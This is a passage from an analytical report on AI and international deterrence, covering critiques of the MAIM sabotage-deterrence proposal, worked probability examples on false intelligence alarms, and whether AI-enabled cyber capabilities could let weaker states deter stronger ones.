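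Monitoring is a larger task when development is spread across many sites. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on the most advanced models, some with several sites, and expects Chinese laboratories to be harder to infiltrate than Western ones. The original paper suggested that AI-assisted verification could help in the far future, when development needs fewer computers in one place. Arnold points out that the tools do not exist yet and might arrive too late. Later work has explored checking the location of chips and using AI to inspect data centres, which Hendrycks and Khoja describe as early but promising.

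Finally, the spying that MAIM requires could cause a crisis. A spy who can tell how close a laboratory is to superintelligence may also be able to steal its methods and speed up a project at home. The target also has a strong incentive to hide its progress and spread false reports that it is behind. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies already spy on rival AI projects. But under MAIM, a mistake would have more serious consequences, because governments would use the spies' findings to decide whether to attack.

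Their broader reply is that poor intelligence would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Frightened governments would consider attacking early in either case, and agreed thresholds and inspections might give them better reasons to wait. This is a good answer to Arnold's fear of a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to. It is less convincing as a defence of standing threats, because a government that has prepared sabotage and promised to use it may act on a doubtful report that it would otherwise have ignored.

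### When most alarms are false

Arnold imagines American officials seeing China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that it is racing ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Even fairly good intelligence could produce many such mistakes if dangerous projects are rare.

Suppose 5% of rival projects are dangerous, and intelligence agencies flag 80% of those and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 2,000 projects, 100 are dangerous, and the agencies flag 80 of them. They also flag 190 of the 1,900 harmless projects. The share of flagged projects that are dangerous is:

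**80 ÷ (80 + 190) = 30%**

The agencies correctly judge 90% of the harmless projects, but about 70% of their alarms are false because harmless projects are much more common. The table shows the effect that different improvements would have.

| Intelligence | Dangerous projects flagged, out of 100 | Harmless projects flagged, out of 1,900 | Share of flagged projects that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
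| As above | 80 | 190 | 30% |
| Finds every dangerous project | 100 | 190 | 34% |
| Halves the false alarm rate to 5% | 80 | 95 | 46% |
| Cuts the false alarm rate to 1% | 80 | 19 | 81% |
| Requires two independent sources to agree | 64 | 19 | 77% |

Clearing harmless projects improves the reliability of an alarm much more than finding more of the dangerous ones, which barely helps. This is a strong argument for inspections that let a state prove its data centre is running an ordinary service. Requiring a second source also makes alarms more reliable, but the agencies then miss 36 dangerous projects instead of 20.

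A state that fears total defeat might sabotage an AI project despite a 70% chance that the project isn't dangerous. Suppose the state would lose 1,000 units if a dangerous project succeeded. Sabotage would certainly stop the project, but the state would lose 100 units through retaliation and damaged relations. Leaving the project alone has an expected loss of 300 units, so sabotage is the better choice. The same is true whenever the chance of danger is above 10%.

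Waiting for a second source would reduce the expected loss only from 100 to 90, even if the project could not finish in the meantime. If there is more than about a 5% chance that a dangerous project would finish during the wait, striking at once has the lower expected loss. Rapid progress can therefore make a government act on poor evidence that it would prefer to check.

The calculation depends on the method of sabotage. If bombing the data centre would bring a loss of 500 because the rival might fire back, a 30% chance that the project is dangerous would no longer justify it. The same report can therefore justify a covert cyberattack but not a missile strike, which is a reason to keep milder options available. A state that feared a loss nearly 90 times as large as the harm it would incur through sabotage would have reason to attack even the projects its agencies had not flagged, even though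 only about 1% of those are dangerous.

### Would the threat hold anyone back?

Within days of the original proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, questioned whether it would deter anyone. They argued that a state which gave up its AI programme would lose about as much as one whose programme a rival destroyed, so it might continue despite the threat.

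Suppose dominance is worth 100 to a state, and a modest project that rivals have no reason to fear is worth 10. Suppose also that rivals sabotage every project they flag, with the detection rates above. A dangerous project then has a 20% chance of escaping sabotage, so it is worth 20 on average. The modest project has a 10% chance of being sabotaged by mistake, so it is worth 9, and the state chooses the dangerous project. If sabotage also did 20 units of other damage, the dangerous project would be worth 4 and the modest one 7, so the state would choose the modest one.

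Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some states might try to race anyway, but say the threat of sabotage would force them to spend money on protection that they could have spent on research. Rivals could also encourage these states to choose safer methods by reserving their harshest threats for especially risky ones, such as a recursion.

Rehman and colleagues also doubted that the threat was credible. Mazarr writes that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja have less demanding forms of sabotage in mind, and a state that wanted only to delay one training run would need to hit far fewer targets. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even states with advanced hacking abilities have carried out few very damaging cyberattacks during wars. If AI helped laboratories find and fix flaws in their software,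 cyberattacks might stop working, and a rival would have to rely on missiles. Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could probably prevent the attack.

The critics' other complaint is that nobody has defined when sabotage would be justified. Hendrycks and Khoja name a recursion as one threshold and say deterrence doesn't need precise ones. For comparison, American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, without saying how devastating it would have to be. No rival has taken down the US power grid, but rivals may have left it alone for other reasons. The cases also differ because everyone would know if the grid failed, while a recursion could begin inside a laboratory without any outsider noticing. The two governments might therefore disagree about whether anyone had crossed the threshold. They would need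 to discuss in advance what counts as a recursion and what evidence would show that none was under way, perhaps in the AI dialogue they began in September 2026.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the more basic objection that MAIM works only if the main governments already believe in it. A government that has never considered that its rivals might attack its data centres will not hold back to avoid an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many American security analysts understand the danger and that Chinese analysts are probably just as aware of it. But political leaders may not share the analysts' view, and a laboratory may proceed without consulting either group.

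The effects of even successful sabotage might not last. Knowledge of better algorithms would survive the destruction of a data centre, and researchers elsewhere would keep improving them. By the estimates of algorithmic progress given earlier, a state that lost nine tenths of its computing power could, after 7 to 25 months, train a model on the remaining tenth as good as the one it could have trained before the attack, even if it rebuilt nothing. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is temporary, but hope it would delay superintelligence for some years, until states could set up a more stable system with better verification.

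Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence. They think delaying AI projects could give researchers time to make AI safer, though a long standoff might also encourage states to build AI systems that seek power over their enemies. They cannot say whether MAIM or an unrestrained race would carry the greater risk of nuclear war, and nobody else has good evidence on this.

### Making projects harder to sabotage

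RAND researchers have since proposed nearly the opposite policy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the Cold War developments that made nuclear rivalry more stable, and proposes deterring conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient. Under Mazarr's version, "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence about rival projects, avoid falling far behind, disperse and protect its data centres, and keep enough means of retaliation that no attacker could expect to go unpunished.

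Whether protection would calm a rival depends largely on how quickly AI advances. If progress is gradual, a state that is slightly behind can catch up or adapt, and well-protected data centres on both sides make an attack pointless. If one project could suddenly produce a decisive advantage, protecting it would remove the rival's milder options just when the rival was most frightened. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a state that protected its projects heavily and refused inspections or talks as having confirmed its hostile intentions, while Mazarr would regard much of the same protection as ordinary prudence.

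A state that is ahead could also try to make its lead less frightening. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly commit not to abuse a decisive advantage over its adversaries if it gained one. The paper concludes that this would be hard if adversaries were already confident that the United States would gain and abuse such an advantage, but more promising if they were unsure. In the false-alarm example, suppose these commitments cut the loss that a rival expected from a dangerous project from 1,000 to 300. Sabotage would then be worthwhile only if the chance of danger were above 33%, so a flag that is right 30% of the time would no longer be enough.

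### Where governments stand

Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China seems to think in MAIM's terms yet. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Rendall and colleagues also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

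American policy has emphasized winning the AI race. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, an opinion article from September 2026, cites the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and an executive order that November which compared the task to the Manhattan Project. It contrasts these with the warning in *Superintelligence Strategy*, the MAIM paper, that an open bid for a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke sabotage. When a reporter asked President Trump on 13 September whether the industry should slow down, he replied, "Whoever wins AI wins." None of this amounts to a rejection of MAIM, since a government can race while preparing to sabotage its rival, and *Superintelligence Strategy* itself recommends that the United States stay competitive.

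*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, calls the lack of a clear national AI deterrence strategy "a significant gap in U.S. strategy". It proposes threatening economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences against states that steal American models or attack American data centres. That strategy would therefore try to deter the sabotage that MAIM relies on to restrain the United States. The agenda also recommends keeping the detailed policy largely classified and publishing only a short, less specific statement. If governments work this way, their public statements are weak evidence of whether they have plans to sabotage a rival's AI.

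## Could AI capability let a weaker state deter a stronger one?

Gallois thought that one submarine with nuclear missiles could protect Denmark from the Soviet Union. A weaker state today might hope to get similar protection from AI, by warning a stronger neighbour that an invasion would cost it its power grid, its banks and its ports. For this to work as equalizing deterrence, five things have to be true:

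1. The weaker state can do damage that the stronger state cannot prevent.
2. The stronger state believes this.
3. The capability still works after the weaker state has revealed it.
4. The weaker state can recognize the act it wants to deter and trace it to the stronger state.
5. The damage is so large that the stronger state's remaining doubts do not matter.

All five conditions hold for a nuclear state that has submarines safely at sea and faces an enemy that might invade. Most of them are hard to meet with AI, and the most important of the five is the size of the damage.

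### Doing damage that the stronger state cannot prevent

AI does no damage by itself. Lonergan compares it to electricity, which makes other things work, so a threat based on AI is a threat of a cyberattack, a drone attack or something else that AI has made more effective. Cyberattacks suit a weak state best because they can reach a distant country without an air force or a navy. Lonergan thinks the speed and scale of AI-assisted attacks could make threats of punishment more credible.

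Exploitable software flaws are plentiful. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported in April 2026 that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had found with the model were still unpatched. A state with a similar model could have exploited some of them. But Anthropic was already reporting flaws to the people who could fix them, so that state's supply of usable flaws would have begun to shrink. The stronger state will usually have a better model and more chips to run it on, and it can use both to search its own networks for flaws.

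Nuclear missiles give a weak state a much clearer advantage than AI does. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said the United States was talking about spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a missile defence that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. An attacker can often add decoys for much less than the defender pays for extra interceptors. Winter-Levy considers it an open question whether AI will help cyberattackers or cyberdefenders more.

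The weaker state's AI must also survive a first strike. The state could copy the model onto a few drives and hide them, which is easier than hiding a missile. Using it to retaliate would still take chips, electricity and a connection to the rival's networks, all of which the rival could attack. The weaker state could plant malicious code in the rival's grid beforehand, but the rival might find it.

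### Recognizing the attack

A state can easily recognize an invasion and identify the invader without satellites or chemical analysis, so this part of the argument holds for the act that weak states fear most.

A weaker state's ability to deter a stronger one is much less secure when attacks are covert. The weaker state has fewer investigators, and some of the best evidence may belong to companies in the stronger state. Anthropic's records helped expose the GTG-1002 campaign, but an American company would be unlikely to help a foreign government prove that the United States had attacked it.

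The weaker state also needs its rival to connect the punishment with the offence. Nobody would mistake a nuclear reply for an accident, but a blackout caused by a cyberattack could look like an equipment failure or the work of a third country. The weaker state would have to claim responsibility, giving up the anonymity that normally protects cyberattackers.

### A claim without proof

Suppose a state announces that it has a hidden AI able to disable a rival's power grid, but refuses to prove it. *Brandishing cyberattack capabilities* (Libicki, 2013), a RAND Corporation study, examined how a state might demonstrate that it could carry out a cyberattack. According to ClearanceJobs (2013), "brandishing" in the study is meant to declare a capability, suggest that its owner might use it in particular circumstances, and indicate that it would really hurt. This state has done the first two but has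 given no evidence that the attack would hurt.

A rival learns very little when a weaker state refuses to prove that it has an AI capability. A bluffing state would refuse because it had nothing to show, but a state with a real capability would also refuse, because proof would help the rival find the flaw that the capability exploits.

The announcement may even make the rival less convinced. It will prompt the rival to search its grid, which endangers a real capability but costs a bluffer nothing, so states with the real thing have more reason to keep quiet. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 10% chance that such a state has the capability. It expects 25% of states that have it to announce it, and 40% of states that don't. After the announcement, the chance that the capability is real is:

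**(10% × 25%) ÷ (10% × 25% + 90% × 40%) = 6.5%**

Israel convinced its rivals that it had nuclear weapons while admitting even less, but those rivals knew about its reactor and its missiles. A photograph of a data centre is much weaker evidence that a state can shut down a particular power grid.

### Proof that works once

Suppose instead that the state proves its claim by showing the rival one flaw in the grid's software, and the rival repairs it. Neuman and Poznansky (2016), in *Swaggering in Cyberspace*, recommend doing this deliberately, by privately sending the rival a demand with details of a flaw it didn't know about. They argue that this gives the rival an idea of what other weapons the sender has. They also argue that sacrificing something that took months of work shows determination, and that the choice of flaw shows how much the sender cares about the dispute. Because the message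 is private, the rival can give way without public humiliation.

They think the rival can be reasonably sure that the remaining weapons are at least as damaging as the one it has seen. That is true only if there are others. Suppose the rival initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the sender has a large reserve of flaws and a 70% chance that it has only one. Every state with a reserve would be willing to reveal a flaw, and half of the states with only one would gamble it on a bluff. After the message, the chance that the sender has more is:

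**30% ÷ (30% + 70% × 50%) = 46%**

If AI makes flaws easy to find, the rival has more reason to believe in the reserve. But giving up one that was easy to find is less of a sacrifice, so it shows less determination.

Revealing one flaw may still spoil others. Neuman and Poznansky hope attackers can limit this risk by building a separate tool for each target. But if every tool fits only one target, success against one power station is poor evidence about the next. Neuman and Poznansky also warn that the rival may misread the message. A government that learns in a crisis that an enemy has planted code in its grid might think the attack has already begun.

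### A neutral evaluator

In the most favourable case, the state lets a neutral evaluator confirm the capability without revealing how it works.

Zero-knowledge proofs might replace part of the evaluator's work. Such a proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing the evidence for it. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that produces these proofs for software flaws. The tool turns a program into a very large set of logical checks, which all pass only if someone supplies an input that triggers a flaw. The input's owner supplies it secretly, and after several rounds of messages the other side learns only that the checks passed. The researchers tested the tool on old versions of three programs, including the encryption software OpenSSL, whose Heartbleed flaw leaked private data.

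However, the rival needs to know which program the proof is about and what kind of flaw it concerns, and it could then use its own AI to search that program for the flaw. The proof also covers only one flaw in one program, and to cause a blackout an attacker may need several flaws and a way past the grid's operators.

Anthropic faced a milder version of this problem with the unpatched vulnerabilities it had found. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that withholding the details made some of their claims difficult to verify. They published cryptographic fingerprints of documents describing some of the flaws and promised to release the documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw to the software's maintainers. A state that wanted to keep using a flaw could not promise to reveal it.

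An evaluator could also test the AI on a copy of the rival's grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how secure areas of a chip might confirm that evaluators had tested the right model without revealing the model's secrets. It warns that evaluators may not bring out everything a model can do, but this is less of a concern here because a weaker state trying to frighten its rival would want to help them. The weaker state is more likely to cheat by training the model on the test network beforehand. The rival would be foolish to supply an accurate copy of its grid, so the evaluator would have to use the weaker state's best guess.

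Even an honestly reported finding about a cyber weapon may be out of date as soon as the rival updates its software, whereas Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests are still evidence that its bombs explode.

### How much doubt the damage can absorb

Suppose that, after reading the evaluator's report, the rival is 80% sure that the capability would work. In all three cases, the rival is planning an invasion, so it is certain that the victim would identify it as the attacker, and it sees a 50% chance that the victim would retaliate. For the state that revealed one flaw, assume that any reserve would work. The table shows the expected punishment for three levels of damage.

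| What the weaker state does | Rival's belief in the capability | Damage of 20 | Damage of 100 | Damage of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it without proof | 6.5% | 0.6 | 3 | 32 |
| Reveals one flaw | 46% | 5 | 23 | 230 |
| Admits a neutral evaluator | 80% | 8 | 40 | 400 |

If the invasion is worth 10 to the rival, a threatened loss of 1,000 deters it even when the rival is almost sure the threat is a bluff, while a threatened loss of 20 fails even after a successful evaluation. Proof changes the outcome only in the middle column.

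The argument therefore depends heavily on how much damage an AI-assisted attack would do. In August 2003 a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, most of them for less than two days. It cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion. A blackout ten times as costly would have cost less than the United States spent on the Iraq war in 2008 alone. Losing power for months would be far worse, because water, food and hospitals depend on electricity. But to cause that, an attacker would probably have to destroy equipment faster than engineers could replace it.

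Neuman and Poznansky doubt that the United States would give up Hawaii to avoid a blackout, but think cyber threats might win concessions on lesser interests. Calling off an invasion is easier than surrendering territory, so deterrence should be somewhat easier than the coercion in their example. Still, an AI threat looks almost like the reverse of Gallois's submarine, because it might help Denmark protect its fishing rights but would be a poor guarantee of its existence.

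### Fear of what rivals cannot see

Some defence analysts argued in 2020 that uncertainty could itself deter, because rivals overestimate what they cannot see. If so, a weaker state might not need to prove its AI capability. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* supports part of this argument, holding that states are deeply uncertain about what their competitors know. It cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign discovered inside American infrastructure in 2023. The discovery gave Americans good reason to wonder what else they had missed.

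CNAS's *When machine learning comes to nuclear communication systems* (2020) argues the opposite, that stability largely depends on states judging one another's threats and capabilities well enough to reduce uncertainty. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that because AI is hard to count and tests of it are imprecise, two states might each expect to win and go to war.

Uncertainty alone favours neither view. A rival that is sure the damage would be 50 expects the same punishment, on average, as one that thinks it equally likely to be zero or 100. The second rival is easier to deter only if it concentrates on the worst case or overestimates the damage. Governments have erred in both directions. American analysts overestimated Soviet missiles in 1960 and Iraqi weapons in 2002, but they also expected the first Soviet bomb years later than it came, and DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials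 in 2025. A weak state is probably more likely than a strong one to be underestimated.

Overestimation can also endanger the state that benefits from it. The United States responded to its overestimate of 1960 with a military build-up and to that of 2002 with an invasion. A rival that fears a state's growing AI capability may prefer to attack before it grows further.

Uncertainty helps a weaker state more when it already has nuclear weapons. Lonergan cites Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that AI could improve military deception and act as a "fog of war machine". An attacker that cannot tell real missiles from decoys cannot count on destroying all the real ones. Any that survive could do enormous damage in retaliation, so even a small doubt about the attack's success is a strong reason not to try it.

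### Weapons that AI helps to build

A weaker state could use AI to develop a weapon that it can demonstrate, and nuclear weapons are the obvious choice. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) measures how feasible this is by subtracting the world's ability to detect a secret programme from the programme's ability to hide:

**proliferator's advantage = ability to hide − others' ability to detect**

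The paper judges that detection is currently ahead, so the result is negative. It models the technologies that help proliferators as improving quickly at first and then levelling off, and says that AI might also greatly improve surveillance. The balance could therefore change while a programme is under way, and other states would react. A government that started a programme when it could hide it might be caught before it had a bomb, and the discovery would frighten its enemy.

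A good objection to the claim that AI cannot help a weaker state deter a stronger one is that AI might shorten the path to a nuclear bomb. If it did, more countries could deter great powers. But the bomb would be the deterrent, and the state would still need uranium or plutonium, which AI cannot supply.

AI could also improve weapons that are easier to make, such as drones. A state can demonstrate these without making them useless, but they usually do much less damage. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked bombers deep inside Russia with drones it had smuggled there, and Russia continued the war. A new pathogen might do damage on a nuclear scale, but its owner could hardly prove it worked without releasing it or revealing how to make it. Once released, it might also spread back to the owner's country.

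### Achievements that anyone can check

A weaker state might build a reputation for AI skill by publishing difficult results. For example, Anthropic has reported that Claude Mythos Preview discovered an improved attack on HAWK, a method of signing digital messages. Cryptographers in any country can check the mathematics, and a state that published such a result would not use up a weapon by revealing a secret route into a rival's network.

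Sputnik had a similar effect in 1957, but the rocket that launched it could also carry a warhead to the United States. The connection between a cryptographic result and a blackout is much weaker, because an attacker also needs access to the grid and knowledge of its equipment. Published results might raise a rival's belief from 10% to 30%, which would matter in a dispute where cyber threats were already nearly strong enough to deter. They would not increase the damage that the weaker state could threaten. In the example above, even if the rival were certain that the capability works, a threat of 20 units with a 50% chance of retaliation would give an expected punishment of 10, which only equals the gain from invading.

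### The bombs that already exist

States that have nuclear weapons may not need AI to deter a stronger rival, provided the rival's AI cannot disarm them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways AI might undermine a state's ability to retaliate: finding and destroying all its weapons, disabling the systems that carry its launch orders, or shooting down the missiles it fires.

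They think all three will remain very hard. AI could combine faint signals from many sensors to search for submarines, but the ocean is vast and noisy, and a submarine's owner could confuse the search by playing recordings of submarines underwater. Defenders can hide missile trucks by covering roads with netting, so they don't need AI as good as the attacker's. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. British missile submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation if the government has been destroyed. An attacker also cannot rehearse the complete operation, because a realistic one could look like the start of a real attack.

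Even a small chance of nuclear retaliation can deter an attack, because the damage would be so large. According to Winter-Levy, one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, and even 10% of Russia's or China's arsenal would devastate the United States. Suppose AI gave an attacker a 98% chance of destroying every weapon, and any survivor would certainly do 1,000 units of damage in reply. The expected punishment would be 20 units, twice a gain of 10. Winter-Levy notes that supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been US policy, see a large difference between losing two cities and losing 20. They would value an AI that destroyed most of an enemy's weapons, even if some survived.

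Pimpale (2026) is less confident, arguing in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could endanger this kind of deterrence. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress could change their conclusion. The outcome depends on whether a state can turn new AI into a military advantage faster than its rivals can protect their weapons. Rivals would notice sensors spreading across the ocean, but they might not notice that the United States had become much better at analysing data it already collected, so a weaker state could believe in a deterrent that no longer worked.

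Protecting a nuclear force also has dangers. Driving missile trucks faster makes accidents more likely, and giving junior commanders authority to launch makes an unauthorized launch more likely. Horowitz (2026) expects states to be more likely to integrate AI in ways that could make a war escalate at machine speed if they doubt they could retaliate.

On present evidence, Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the better argument about large, dispersed arsenals, because an attacker would have to solve several hard problems at once and could not test the solution. Their argument is much less reassuring for a country with a small arsenal on one or two bases, and offers no reassurance to a country without nuclear weapons.

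### An advantage gained without an attack

In the cases so far, the stronger state does something hostile that the weaker state could punish. It might instead pull ahead through research and economic growth. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that the country leading in AI could eventually produce more than 99% of global output, but only if it tried hard to. It could do this without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

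*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates how this could happen. Two economies follow the same growth curve, but one is further along it. At time *t* the size of an economy is:

**E(t) = e^(tⁿ)**

If *n* is 1, both grow at the same constant rate and their relative sizes never change. If *n* is greater than 1, growth accelerates and the gap widens. The table shows how many times larger the leader is if it is half a period ahead.

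| Period | Constant growth (n = 1) | Accelerating growth (n = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 26 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 70 |

After four periods of accelerating growth, the leader has about 99% of the two economies' combined output, although it was never more than half a period ahead. This result depends on growth continuing to accelerate and on the follower not closing the time lag. A RAND report describes an unresolved disagreement over whether rivals will invest and imitate until the lead erodes, as with earlier technologies, or whether AGI might let the leader entrench its position permanently.

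A threat of retaliation is badly suited to stopping such growth. Suppose the eventual advantage is worth 200 units and the weaker state could do 1,000 units of damage. If the stronger state tried to seize the whole advantage by invading, it might expect a 30% chance of retaliation. The expected punishment would be 300, enough to deter it. But suppose it gains the advantage through 40 steps worth 5 each, such as building a data centre or training a new model. A nuclear strike in response to any one of these would be very unlikely. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected punishment for each step is 1, which is less than the gain of 5, so the stronger state takes all 40.

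Economic superiority does not automatically bring control, however. Winter-Levy observes that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times the economic power of North Korea, yet have little success coercing it on matters it cares about. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. A nuclear state could therefore fall far behind and still protect its independence, provided the leading state didn't use its wealth to overcome the weaker state's deterrent. A state without nuclear weapons would have no comparable protection.

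Rendall and colleagues, citing a tradition that goes back to Thucydides, note that fear of being overtaken can itself lead to war. The weaker state might therefore threaten sabotage while it still can. The leading state might try to prove that it would not abuse its advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* models this attempt by reversing a game of Fearon's in which a state tries to show that it is willing to fight. The leading state can accept a loss now, or arrange to suffer one later if it breaks its word.

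The weaker state could also name a trigger in advance, as Kennedy did over Cuba. It might threaten to respond if the stronger state built more than a certain number of missile interceptors, which satellites and spies could help it count. But that trigger would not cover better analysis of existing intelligence, which might reveal where the weaker state's missiles were even if the stronger state built nothing new.
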